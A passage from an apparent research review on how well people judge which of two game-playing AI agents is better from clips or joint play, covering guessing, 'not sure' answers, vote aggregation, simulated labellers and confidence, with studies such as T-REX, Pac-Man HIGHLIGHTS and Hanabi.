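The researchers collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one as the group's verdict. They dropped a pair if "not sure" was the most common answer or if there was a tie for first place. Twelve recordings make 66 different pairs. Brown and colleagues also mention 132 sequences of two videos, which is the number of pairs if order matters. The table uses 66 because a total of 132 would mean that more than half of the pairs in every game had no usable verdict, which is hard to believe for a game like Breakout, where the verdicts were 88% correct.

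| Game | Pairs with a usable verdict (of 66) | Pairs dropped | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 59 | 7 | 52 | 88.1% |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 7 | 50 | 84.7% |
| Seaquest | 56 | 10 | 45 | 80.4% |
| Pong | 54 | 12 | 43 | 79.6% |
| Hero | 58 | 8 | 45 | 77.6% |
| Q*bert | 58 | 8 | 44 | 75.9% |
| Beam Rider | 54 | 12 | 34 | 63.0% |
| Enduro | 58 | 8 | 34 | 58.6% |
| All games | 456 | 72 | 347 | 76.1% |

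The main text of the paper gives the range as 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro.

The workers failed to reach a usable verdict on 72 of 528 pairs, or about 14%. This isn't the share of "not sure" answers. The researchers drop a pair when three workers choose A and three choose B, even though nobody said they were unsure. A usable pair can also include two "not sure" answers, for example when three workers choose A, one chooses B and two can't decide. Based on the results in the table, the share of "not sure" answers could be as low as zero or as high as about 42%. We would need the individual votes to narrow this down.

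The accuracy figures are also for groups of six, so they aren't comparable with the 54% to 71% for individual choices in the Pac-Man study. Voting cancels out some individual mistakes. If six people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a vote that isn't tied will be right about 91% of the time. So the typical worker was probably less accurate than the table suggests, especially in the games where the verdicts were most often right.

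These workers also saw whole games instead of about 14 seconds of clips, and the recordings covered a wide range of skill. Brown and colleagues hid the score from the program that learned the reward, but they don't say in their description of the labelling task whether they hid it from the workers. If the workers could see the score, they may have reached some of their correct verdicts by reading it.

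The researchers expected some workers to click at random to finish quickly, and described the labels as a worst case for human accuracy. They relied on the vote to limit the effect of random clicks, and don't describe any check on whether workers watched the videos. One careless worker among six can easily change the result when the vote is close, but seldom otherwise.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

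Six answers to the same question are also some evidence of whether people were guessing, because people who guess independently often disagree. If all six workers choose between A and B at random, they will split three to three on 31% of pairs, or about 21 of 66.

Accuracy was lowest for Enduro, a racing game, where the workers' verdicts were right on 34 of 58 pairs. That isn't clearly better than the 29 expected from guessing. But the researchers dropped only eight pairs, nearly as few as in Breakout. A single "not sure" answer prevents a tie by leaving five votes, but even the mix of random choices and "not sure" answers that minimizes dropped pairs would lose about 14 or 15 on average. The workers therefore seem to have agreed with each other more often than guessers would.

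The six workers probably agreed because they noticed the same features of the videos, and these features often pointed to the worse driver. They could also have agreed by guessing, if guessers tend to click on the left-hand video and all six saw the same video on the left. But the figure of 132 sequences suggests that the researchers showed each pair in both orders, which would mostly prevent this.

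Adding more workers would help with guesses, because random votes tend to cancel out as the group grows, but it would only enlarge the majority for the wrong video when workers share a misunderstanding. Someone who looked only at the 58.6% might conclude that people couldn't see any difference between the drivers and ask for more votes, when explaining the scoring or showing different footage might work better.

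The workers' judgements were also poor training data in Enduro. The agent that T-REX trained on them averaged 0.03 points, compared with 586.8 with rankings by true score. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the noisy labels. But accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome, because the judgements for Beam Rider were only slightly more accurate, at 63%, and the agent trained on them averaged 3,457 points, about as many as with the true rankings (3,336). Wrong labels may do more harm when they all favour the same bad behaviour than when they are random. These results can't settle this, because each is the best of only three training runs and the two games differ in many other ways.

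### Studies that don't record doubt

Knox and colleagues' delivery-game study gives a rough idea of how often people say they can't decide. The 50 people in the analysis gave between 2,000 and 2,500 answers, and 1,812 remained after the researchers removed the "can't tell" answers. If the researchers removed no other answers from these participants, "can't tell" made up between 9% and 28% of the answers. The participants knew exactly how the game was scored, so the rate could be quite different for people comparing two unfamiliar agents.

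Knox and colleagues also offered "same" as a separate answer, which distinguishes people who judged two clips equally good from people who couldn't tell. The T-REX workers had to use "not sure" in both cases.

Many studies offer neither answer. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train an agent from comparisons, in which a person sees two behaviours and gives a binary label for the one they prefer. The training data then record only a winner and a loser for each pair, so a pair on which the person guessed looks the same as one on which they were certain.

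Taranovic and colleagues focus on labels from an "oracle", a program with access to information such as the true rewards. This avoids guessing in their experiments, because the program can consistently pick the behaviour with the higher reward even if the difference is tiny. A person shown the same two clips might see no difference. Results based on oracle labels therefore don't show how well a method would cope with human guesses.

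A "not sure" button wouldn't be enough to measure guessing in studies that pay for correct answers. In the Pac-Man study, a participant with no idea could expect to earn 5 cents by picking an agent at random, so if "not sure" paid nothing, they would earn less on average by answering honestly. Paying 5 cents for "not sure" would remove this penalty, but people who dislike risk might then choose it even when they had a fairly good idea of the answer.

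Researchers could instead require participants to choose, pay them for correct choices, and then ask whether each choice was a guess, with no effect on the payment. Participants would have little reason to hide their doubts, and every answer would still count towards accuracy. The researchers could also check how often the reported guesses were right. If about 50% were right, people had probably learned nothing useful from the videos of those pairs. If the figure was closer to 60%, some people who thought they were guessing must have noticed something useful.

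## What accuracy reveals about guessing

Even if a study didn't record guesses, its accuracy figure limits how much guessing there can have been. The simplest estimate assumes that people either know the answer or toss a coin. If they know it for a share *k* of their choices, they get all of those right and half of the rest, so accuracy is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

Solving for *k* gives *k* = 2*p* − 1. The *estimated guess share*, 1 − *k*, is therefore 2(1 − *p*), or twice the error rate, because a guess is as likely to be right as wrong. Psychologists call this calculation the correction for guessing.

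In Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were right 70% of the time. If people either know the answer or guess with a 50% chance of being right, this group knew the answer for 40% of their choices and guessed the other 60%. People who saw random clips were right 54% of the time, so by the same calculation they knew the answer for 8% of their choices and guessed the other 92%. The calculation doubles the uncertainty in accuracy, so the interval of 45–64% for random clips becomes an estimated guess share of 72–110%, though a share above 100% is impossible.

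### Why people report far fewer guesses

The formula counts every wrong answer as an unlucky guess, but some people choose the wrong agent because the footage misled them. Suppose people know the answer for a share *k* of choices, have the wrong idea for a share *m*, and toss a coin for the rest. Accuracy then reveals only the difference between knowledge and wrong ideas, *k* − *m* = 2*p* − 1. All three of these groups would be right 70% of the time:

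| Know the answer | Have the wrong idea | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% |

If people are right 70% of the time, at most 60% of their choices were coin tosses, and possibly none were. When accuracy is below 50%, the original formula gives a negative share of known answers. In Solomon and colleagues' study, people who judged harmful updates on a familiar board were right 42% of the time, which would mean they knew the answer for −16% of their choices. Coin tosses alone could produce such a result only through bad luck.

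People may also guess without saying so. *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) compared forced choice with a question that included a "not sure" option, using a task with a known correct answer. People saw two images for five seconds, one with 300 dots and the other with between 302 and 340, and were asked which had more. Each person judged 40 pairs with each kind of question, in random order. The totals below cover 235 people.

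| Answer | Forced choice | With a "not sure" option |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,695 (71.7%) | 6,092 (65.3%) |
| Wrong | 2,637 (28.3%) | 2,309 (24.7%) |
| Not sure | | 931 (10.0%) |

Based on the forced choices, people guessed an estimated 57% of the time, but they said they were unsure only 10% of the time. The hardest pairs, with 300 and 302 dots, suggest that much of this difference was unreported guessing. People chose "not sure" for only 64 of these 464 pairs. They gave a definite answer for the other 400 and were right 210 times, when guessing alone would average 200.

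### Weak evidence instead of none

The correction for guessing is based on what psychologists call high-threshold theory. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains that, under this theory, a person reports a signal without error if it passes a threshold and guesses at random if it doesn't.

*Signal detection theory* has no such threshold. In this theory, people never guess at random. Every choice uses some evidence, but the evidence is noisy and sometimes favors the wrong option. In Thurstone's model of comparison, which works this way, 70% accuracy means that the evidence favors the better agent by 0.52 standard deviations on average and favors the worse one 30% of the time.

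People might still call some of these choices guesses. Suppose they do so whenever the evidence for either agent is weaker than a quarter of a standard deviation. They would then report guessing on 17% of choices and be right on 53% of those, compared with 73% of the rest. The correction for guessing would put the share of guesses at 60%, more than three times the share they reported, even though everyone reported honestly.

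The two theories make different predictions about second choices. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* (2010), five people tried to detect a faint touch that came in one of three time intervals, then named the most likely interval and the second most likely. According to threshold theory, people make mistakes only when they feel nothing, so the second choice after a wrong first one should be right 50% of the time. It was right 67% of the time, so people had some information even when their first choice was wrong. Signal detection theory with equal, bell-shaped noise would predict about 77%, given that first choices were right 77.7% of the time. The result falls between the two predictions, perhaps because people's attention sometimes wandered and they then guessed.

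*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) compared a signal-detection model with one in which people guess whenever the evidence falls within an interval of uncertainty. The signal-detection model explained 18 of 19 sets of choices better, after a penalty for the guessing model's extra parameters. When the researchers simplified the guessing model, the signal-detection model did better on all 19. They had picked these sets because people showed a bias in how they decided, so the result may not hold as strongly for unbiased choices.

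### When people say they guessed

If people are right more than half the time when they say they are guessing, they aren't choosing at random. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on learning and perception, calls this test the *guessing criterion*. Researchers have mostly applied it to faint or very brief images. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (Micher, Mazenko and Lamy, 2024) notes that people can tell apart images they rate as invisible at better than chance. It also describes a dispute over whether people process these images unconsciously or see a little of them and still call them invisible.

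Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, asked participants to make two judgements and say which they trusted more, so the results don't depend on what people are willing to call a guess. If participants were using information without awareness, they would do better than chance on a judgement without trusting it more than a pure guess. Peters and Lau found no sign of this. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets* (2024) reports a similar test on tiny misalignments between lines, which found some signs of unconscious perception but no conclusive evidence. Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, point out that people can seem to perceive something unconsciously just because they are cautious and need stronger evidence to say they saw it than to choose correctly.

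This dispute matters less for comparing agents, because reported guesses would be right more than 50% of the time under either explanation. A researcher who discarded them would lose useful information. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate reported guesses are when people watch AI agents, and results from people who see a flash may not apply to viewers who have time to think about a video.

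The dot experiment gives a rough estimate for a slower task. People gave 603 more right answers when they had to choose than when they could say "not sure", which they did 931 times. If their definite answers were equally accurate in both formats, they would have been right in about 65% of those 931 cases under forced choice. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure is probably above 50% but could be much closer to it. Signal detection theory would predict a figure near 50% if people said "not sure" only when their evidence was weakest. A figure of 65% would make more sense if some cautious people said "not sure" even when they had a fair idea of the answer.

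### Guess rates and lapse rates

Researchers who test people at many levels of difficulty often fit a *psychometric function*, a curve that relates accuracy to the strength of the signal. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual form:

*ψ*(*x*) = *γ* + (1 − *γ* − *λ*)*F*(*x*).

For a choice between two agents, *x* could be the gap in their performance, and *F* rises from 0 towards 1 as that gap grows. The *guess rate*, *γ*, is the accuracy of someone with no evidence, which is 0.5 here. Despite its name, it isn't the share of answers that are guesses. The *lapse rate*, *λ*, is the error rate that would remain however large the gap became. If *λ* is 5%, accuracy never rises above 95%. If those errors come from random clicking, people must be clicking at random on 10% of trials, because half of their random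 clicks are right.

A good fit doesn't show that people guess. With no lapses, the formula becomes *ψ* = ½ + ½*F*, which is the correction for guessing with *F* in place of *k*. But if *F*(*x*) is 2Φ(*x*/σ) − 1, the same formula reduces to Φ(*x*/σ), the curve from Thurstone's theory, in which nobody guesses. Researchers need extra evidence, such as confidence ratings or second choices, to tell the two theories apart.

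Ignoring lapses can distort the rest of the curve, since a few careless errors on easy pairs make people seem less sensitive to the gap than they are. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* therefore fixes the guess rate at 0.5 and lets the lapse rate vary between 0 and 10%. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues that some lapses are not careless but deliberate attempts to learn what the other option brings. According to *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (2024), the influence of earlier trials can also look like lapses.

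Very easy questions help researchers find careless participants. Jenadeleh and colleagues included ten pairs in each format with 300 dots on one side and about 450 on the other. They excluded the 19 people who got three or more of these wrong or skipped five or more questions. A study of agents could do the same by pairing an expert with an agent that moves at random, provided the clips make the difference obvious.

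### Adding a "not sure" answer

A "not sure" option gives researchers a third outcome, and there are two standard ways to extend the Bradley–Terry model to include it. Give the better agent a strength *u* and the worse one a strength *v*, so that people pick the better agent with probability *u*/(*u* + *v*) when they have to choose. (Each strength is *e* raised to the power of the agent's Bradley–Terry score.)

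Rao and Kupper proposed one extension in 1967. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, they reasoned that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes out the probabilities:

- better agent: *u*/(*u* + *κv*)
- worse agent: *v*/(*κu* + *v*)
- not sure: whatever remains

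A larger *κ* means a more cautious judge, and *κ* = 1 restores the forced choice.

Davidson's 1970 model assumes that adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. The probabilities of choosing the better agent, the worse agent and "not sure" are in the proportions *u* : *v* : *ν*√(*uv*), where a larger *ν* means more "not sure" answers.

The table compares the models, with *κ* = 1.5 and *ν* = 0.5 chosen so that people say "not sure" 20% of the time when two agents perform equally well.

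| Forced-choice accuracy | Model | Better agent | Worse agent | Not sure | Accuracy of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Either | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 75% | Rao–Kupper | 67% | 18% | 15% | 79% |
| 75% | Davidson | 62% | 21% | 18% | 75% |
| 90% | Rao–Kupper | 86% | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| 90% | Davidson | 78% | 9% | 13% | 90% |

In both models, people are less likely to say "not sure" as the gap grows. In Rao and Kupper's model, allowing "not sure" removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so definite answers become more accurate. In Davidson's model, it removes the same share of each, so accuracy doesn't change. In the dot experiment, definite answers were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% under forced choice. Rao and Kupper's model predicts a rise of roughly 2 points, so the result is closer to Davidson's, but sampling error could account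 for much of the difference.

The simplest alternative is to count each "not sure" as half a vote for each side, which often works well when such answers are rare. In an example from *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), 186 students preferred to study in London, 91 in Paris, and 26 had no preference. Splitting the 26 evenly gives an estimated 66% preference for London. A threshold model gives 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference, which is nearly the same once the 11% is split. Cattelan warns that the results can differ more when many people have no preference.

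Forced choice helps because everyone must use whatever evidence they have. If "not sure" is an option, a cautious person and a bold person will give different answers from the same evidence, so the number of "not sure" answers depends on caution as well as knowledge. Mantiuk compared four ways of judging image quality and found that forced choice between pairs had the smallest measurement variance and took the least time.

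García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue against using accuracy to infer how often people guess, because undecided people may not guess evenly between the two options. If they tend to pick the first or left-hand option, researchers can't separate what people perceived from how they guessed. Randomly assigning agents to sides keeps this habit from favoring the better agent on average, but it doesn't reveal who was undecided.

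The dot experiment gives some support to the "not sure" option. People rated the task as slightly less mentally demanding with it (a median of 75 out of 100, compared with 77.5), although their overall workload scores didn't differ significantly. Accuracy also followed the number of dots more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.83. A psychometric function without lapses fitted the "not sure" data acceptably (p = 0.270) but the forced-choice data poorly (p = 0.008). The poor fit may be partly due to the curve itself, which gives 57% accuracy under forced choice even when both images have the same number of dots. However, forced choice gave a slightly more precise estimate of how many extra dots people needed to be right 75% of the time.

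### How simulated labellers guess

Researchers who train agents from comparisons often replace people with a program that knows the true rewards, and add errors to make it more human. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a widely used set of such simulated labellers. The program handles each pair of clips in this order:

1. *Skip:* if both clips have a return below a threshold, it discards the pair.
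2. *Equal:* if the two returns differ by less than another threshold, it gives each clip half a vote.
3. *Choice:* otherwise it picks a clip, either always the one with the higher return or with probabilities from a Bradley–Terry curve.
4. *Mistake:* it reverses the choice with a fixed probability, 10% in the experiments.

Only some of these settings represent guessing. The "skip" setting discards pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, even if one is clearly better. The "equal" setting represents someone who admits they can't tell. The "mistake" setting lowers average accuracy as much as replacing 20% of the labels with coin tosses would, but it affects easy and hard pairs equally, so it resembles a lapse more than doubt.

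Lee and colleagues tested one setting at a time and found that two training methods often did poorly when choices were reversed or drawn at random, but coped well when labellers skipped pairs or gave each option half a vote. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, skipped pairs and half votes helped more than perfect labels did. Training therefore seems to suffer less when labellers admit doubt than when they guess.

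Mu and colleagues limit the guesses to close pairs instead. Their program labels two clips at random if the full runs they come from differ in return by less than a set share of the recent average. With a share of 30%, 52 to 76% of the labels were random, depending on the task and on how the program chose pairs. This is a strict form of high-threshold theory, since the program labels every other pair correctly. If half of the random labels were right, 62 to 74% of all labels would be correct. Real viewers' accuracy probably changes more gradually with the difference in return.

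*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) still uses the B-Pref errors and applies all of them at once, including one that makes the labeller give more weight to the end of a clip. Kim and Choi found that their training method kept its advantage over others with these noisy labels. But they trained every reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of error-free labels, so the experiment gives little evidence about cases where guesses spoil the reward model itself.

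### How many choices a study needs

A study needs many choices to show that people did better than guessing. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, with a two-sided test, it needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

independent choices, where *p* is the true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 54% | about 1,220 |
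| 60% | about 194 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Huber and colleagues collected 96 choices from people who saw random clips. Even if the choices were independent, the study would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant result only if these people's true accuracy was about 64% or higher. Their measured accuracy of 54% therefore doesn't show that they learned nothing.

Several answers from one person give less information than the same number from different people. Someone who misunderstands the scoring may get most pairs wrong, and someone who misjudges one agent may get every pair with that agent wrong. Cattelan therefore considers it more realistic to treat one judge's comparisons as dependent. If each person gives *m* answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many answers as it would if the answers were independent. With nine answers each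 and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.8, so telling 60% accuracy from 50% would take about 349 answers from 39 people instead of 194 from 22.

Researchers can allow for this without estimating the correlation. Jenadeleh and colleagues drew 235 people at random from their sample, with repeats allowed, and kept all the answers of each person they drew. They did this 1,000 times and calculated their intervals from the spread of the results.

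### Taking a vote

When five independent judges vote on the same pair and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% |

An average accuracy of 60% can come from a mix of easy and misleading pairs. If people are right 80% of the time on the easy half and 40% on the misleading half, a majority vote of five people is right 94% of the time on the easy pairs and 32% on the misleading ones, or 63% overall. Voting then improves accuracy much less than the 60% average would suggest.

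A vote also gives a careless judge as much weight as a careful one. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, instead estimate each person's reliability from how their answers vary with everyone else's, then give reliable people more weight. The method doesn't require the right answers. In tests with simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, it helped most when some members were much more accurate than others.

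Chhan and colleagues gave most of their simulated people error rates between 15% and 40%, based on the 12–37% they took from Brown and colleagues' Atari study. But the Atari figures are for combined verdicts, and individual workers probably made more errors. The method also assumes that people err independently and that most of them judge by the right goal. If most of a crowd misreads an agent in the same way, the method will tend to give more weight to the people who share the mistake.

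## Why people choose the worse agent with confidence

When people guess between two agents, about half pick each one, whereas a misleading clip leads most people to pick the worse agent. If 40 people all guess on a pair, there is about a 96% chance that between 14 and 26 of them will pick the worse agent. The chance that 30 or more will is about 1 in 900, so a result like that suggests that something in the footage made the worse agent look better. People misled this way have a reason for their choice and may feel sure of it.

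### What misled viewers noticed

Amir and Amir's participants often thought from the opening clips that the best Pac-Man player was reckless. One complained that it "made some risky turns which will end his play" before the other player's. Those turns may have helped make it good, since luring ghosts towards a large pellet is risky but brings a big reward, which the opening clips didn't show. One participant, explaining why other clips of good play were more helpful, praised the player's skill at "leading the ghosts".

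The participant who expected the best player to die sooner could have been right, since a viewer can judge the danger correctly and still be wrong about the score. Amir and Amir report how many points each player scored, but not how long it survived.

In the Frogger study, a participant wrote that the expert "seems very indecisive", while the agent with half as much training "seems to have a plan and is going with it". Amitai and Amir trace such comments to one clip in which the expert's frog leaps between logs. The logs move, so hopping between them could be a sensible way to wait for an opening, but it looks like hesitation to someone who expects the frog to head straight across. Amitai and Amir inferred the clip's effect from participants' comments and didn't test it by showing the summary without the clip.

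Participants who saw both frogs on one screen also looked for signs of purpose. One preferred the expert because it was "pushing ahead further". This sign was more reliable in those videos because the frogs started from the same place and viewers could see which one made more progress.

Looking steady may even lower an agent's score. Mayer and colleagues tuned the agents in their target-catching game partly to look steady. In pilot tests, people found an agent erratic if it changed its plan too readily and rigid if it hardly ever did, so the researchers let the agents switch only when a new plan was worth at least 20% more points. An agent following this rule will pass up a plan worth 15% more, and viewers may find it more competent for doing so.

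Viewers can also give too much weight to a single event. Suppose that the better of two agents hesitates in 10% of its clips and the worse one in 20%. A viewer sees five random clips of each, with one hesitation by agent A and none by agent B. If either agent was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that B is better are now

(0.20 / 0.10) × (0.90 / 0.80) = 2.25 to 1,

or a probability of 69%. The viewer should lean towards B, but has no reason to be sure. If hesitation has nothing to do with the score, the clip shouldn't affect the choice at all.

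Some of Amir and Amir's participants judged players by how much of the maze they had cleared, but that also depends on how late in the game the clip comes. Another participant approved of a player because it "went the way I would have", which is a good test only if the viewer plays well. A beginner who uses it will tend to favor agents that play like beginners, and will mark down an expert for moves a beginner wouldn't think of. Sequeira and Gervasio similarly suspect that their participants misjudged agents that didn't fit their ideas of how a normal Frogger player behaves.

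Technical displays can lead viewers to make new mistakes. When Huber and colleagues tried out their saliency maps, which highlight what influenced an agent's decision, some people saw an agent that hadn't yet learned which information was important and took its widely scattered highlights as a sign of skill. They reasoned that it was considering more information.

People seem to rely more on general impressions when the clips don't show what an agent can do. With HIGHLIGHTS clips of the two easier pairs of Pac-Man agents, participants typically mentioned a specific ability, such as eating ghosts, whereas with the opening clips they typically described their overall impression of the agent's play. This fits the accuracy results, but the written reasons can't prove that the impressions caused the errors, because people may have chosen first and looked for a reason afterwards.

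### Confidence and accuracy

The studies give little evidence that people know when footage is misleading. If they did, researchers could ask how confident they were and discount answers given with low confidence. The table compares how different videos affected accuracy and confidence. In the 2018 study, the hardest pair of players had trained for 200 and 400 games, the medium pair for 400 and 2,000, and the easiest pair for 200 and 2,000.

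| Study | Videos compared | Effect on accuracy | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, first experiment | HIGHLIGHTS against first-seen clips | Higher on all three pairs | Higher on the medium and easiest pairs |
| Amir and Amir, first experiment | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | Higher on the medium pair | No difference on the medium pair, mixed on the easiest |
| Amir and Amir, second experiment | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | Higher on all three pairs | No difference |
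| Amir and Amir, second experiment | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | Higher on the hardest pair | Higher on the hardest and easiest pairs |
| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | DISAGREEMENTS against HIGHLIGHTS | Higher on all three pairs | No significant difference |
| Huber and colleagues, saliency maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips, both without maps | 70% against 54% | No obvious difference |

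On the medium pair in the first experiment, people were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir report opposite results for the easiest pair. They write that people were significantly more confident with random clips, then in the next sentence that people were significantly more confident with HIGHLIGHTS. One of these findings is probably about the hardest pair, which they don't mention in that comparison.

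Confidence had some relation to accuracy. People were less sure of their choices with the first-seen clips than with HIGHLIGHTS, even on the easiest pair, where the first-seen clips misled them most. They may have sensed that these clips showed little. But in Frogger, the joint videos made people much more accurate without making them significantly more confident. With 74 participants, the study could have missed a small difference in confidence, but probably not a large one.

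Amir and Amir suggest that people feel sure because they don't know what a short summary leaves out. Sequeira and Gervasio's results fit this explanation. Their summaries of Frogger players ranged from very informative to badly misleading, yet people's average confidence varied little between them, and they didn't count the overall difference as significant (p = 0.047). People were most confident after watching a single sequence in which a player got out of difficulty. Their judgements from that summary were fairly accurate, but a coherent story might also convince people when it's unrepresentative.

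Written summaries may raise people's confidence by interpreting the agent's behaviour for them. In the user study of *From Actions to Words*, participants answered three questions about which agent a summary described. They were significantly more confident with text than with video on one question, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly on any of them. Some said they had to interpret the videos themselves, while the text explained what the agent was doing. Readers who accept such an explanation may have less reason to doubt their own judgement, whether or not it is correct.

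These comparisons are between groups or kinds of video, so they don't show whether a person felt less sure when they were wrong. Huber and colleagues checked this in their saliency-map study and found nothing they considered interesting. The only difference they mention is that people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps were slightly more confident when describing single agents. That group also spent less time on each description.

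Confidence ratings are useful only if people give high ratings more often when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 choices are correct. If people feel confident about 60% of their correct choices and 30% of their wrong ones, 36 of the 48 confident choices are correct, or 75%. If they feel confident about half of each, only 60% of the confident choices are correct, so a researcher who keeps only those discards half the data without improving accuracy. When a clip makes the worse agent look impressive, the confident choices could be less accurate than the rest.

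Letting people look for evidence themselves may help them match their confidence to it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a small study of ASQ-IT, a system that lets people query an agent's behaviour, in which participants had to work out what triggered a behaviour. Six of the eight who used ASQ-IT adjusted their confidence as the evidence justified, for example by lowering it when they saw something that didn't fit their theory. But one became more confident in a theory that was only partly right, which the researchers put down to confirmation bias.

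Five other participants watched HIGHLIGHTS videos instead. Three of them lost confidence because the videos didn't help them check their ideas. Four of the five had started with the right answer, so at least two of the three who lost confidence had been right. The study had only 13 participants, too few to show how common either problem is.

### When people play with the agents

Two studies of teamwork also found that people could dislike an agent that performed well. The participants in these studies played with the agents instead of only watching them, so they were also judging each agent as a partner.

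In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play a card game with each of two AI agents. The two players build five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give each other only a few hints. Each person played three games with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer, and three with Other-Play, which learned the game by reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell people which agent was which.

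Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people significantly favored SmartBot on seven questions that compared the two directly. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, and found it more reliable and easier to understand. They also thought it understood them better, understood the game better, and was the better Hanabi player.

A high score with an agent didn't always make people prefer it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, but all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Over three games with each agent, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. These results don't show that Other-Play was the better partner in general, because the cards varied from game to game and the researchers chose these participants because they had a very good result with it.

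After each game, participants also rated the team's performance and the agent's play. Their ratings of the team rose slightly with the score, with correlations of about 0.28, but their ratings of the agent had no significant correlation with it. Their opinion of the agent therefore seems to have depended on something other than the score. This is partly unavoidable in a cooperative game, since the score doesn't show which partner was responsible for it.

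Siu and colleagues think the main problem was that people couldn't tell what the Other-Play agent was trying to do. Some agents trained with this method use a hint about colour to tell their partner to discard a particular card, a convention a person would have no way of knowing. One participant complained that they gave the agent information and it "just throws it away". If an agent breaks a convention that people take for granted, its move can look like a blunder even when it makes sense under the agent's own conventions.

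The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced at the game rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experts may rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner that plays in an unfamiliar way. They should notice more mistakes than novices, but they may also misread unusual moves as errors more often, which is a reason to be careful about using them to judge agents by eye.

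Mayer and colleagues kept the players' scores on the screen throughout their study, which helps to separate dislike of an agent from misjudgement of its skill. People seldom chose the high-scoring agent that ignored its human partner, but when targets were scarce they rated it about as competent as two of the other agents, so a low opinion of its skill doesn't explain why they rejected it.

The researchers examined what predicted the 287 participants' choices of agent. Neither the agent's score nor the participant's own score had a notable effect. Participants tended to choose agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they disliked falling behind an agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that often took targets the participant was already chasing. Participants' ratings of the agents predicted 81 to 84% of their choices, compared with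 62% for scores and other measures of play.

One rating that predicted people's choices was how similar the agent's playing style was to their own. This resembles the remark about Pac-Man going "the way I would have", but the direction of the effect is unclear. People rated the agents after playing with both, so they may have felt that an agent played like them because they liked it.

An agent didn't have to perform much worse to be liked. One agent used the same planning method as the unpopular one but left alone any targets that its partner was about to catch. People chose it in 65% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 62% when they were plentiful. Its teams scored nearly as much as the unpopular agent's with scarce targets and slightly more with plentiful ones, though that last difference wasn't significant.

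### When a preference for caution is reasonable

A person may have good reasons to prefer a careful or predictable agent if the average score isn't all that matters. Suppose one agent scores 3,000 points in 70% of games and nothing in the rest, while another always scores 1,800. The first has a higher average of 2,100 points, but someone who needs 1,500 points from a single game should choose the second because it always scores enough.

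Predictability is also useful to someone who has to work with an agent or step in when it fails. A Hanabi player who understands their partner's hints can plan around them, and a driver who knows how a car behaves near a junction can tell when something is wrong. Predictability matters less when an agent works alone, because the user mostly cares about the result.

The choice of measure can also reverse which agent is better. In Huber and colleagues' 2023 Pac-Man study, a viewer who picked the ghost-avoiding agent for its caution would have chosen the one that scored the fewest points of the three but was by far the best at surviving.

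This defence doesn't cover every wrong choice. The Frogger question was about performance, so a participant who chose a weaker frog for its apparent sense of purpose made a mistake. The Hanabi players reasonably preferred a partner they could understand, but they also believed that SmartBot was the better player, which the scores didn't support. They may have thought it was more skilled because they liked it.

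Researchers can tell a mistake from a difference in priorities by asking people which agent they expect to score more and which they would rather use. Someone who names the higher-scoring agent but would rather use the other has a different priority. If they prefer the lower-scoring agent because they expect it to score more, they have made a mistake that better footage might correct.

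## Comparing robots and language-model agents in pairs

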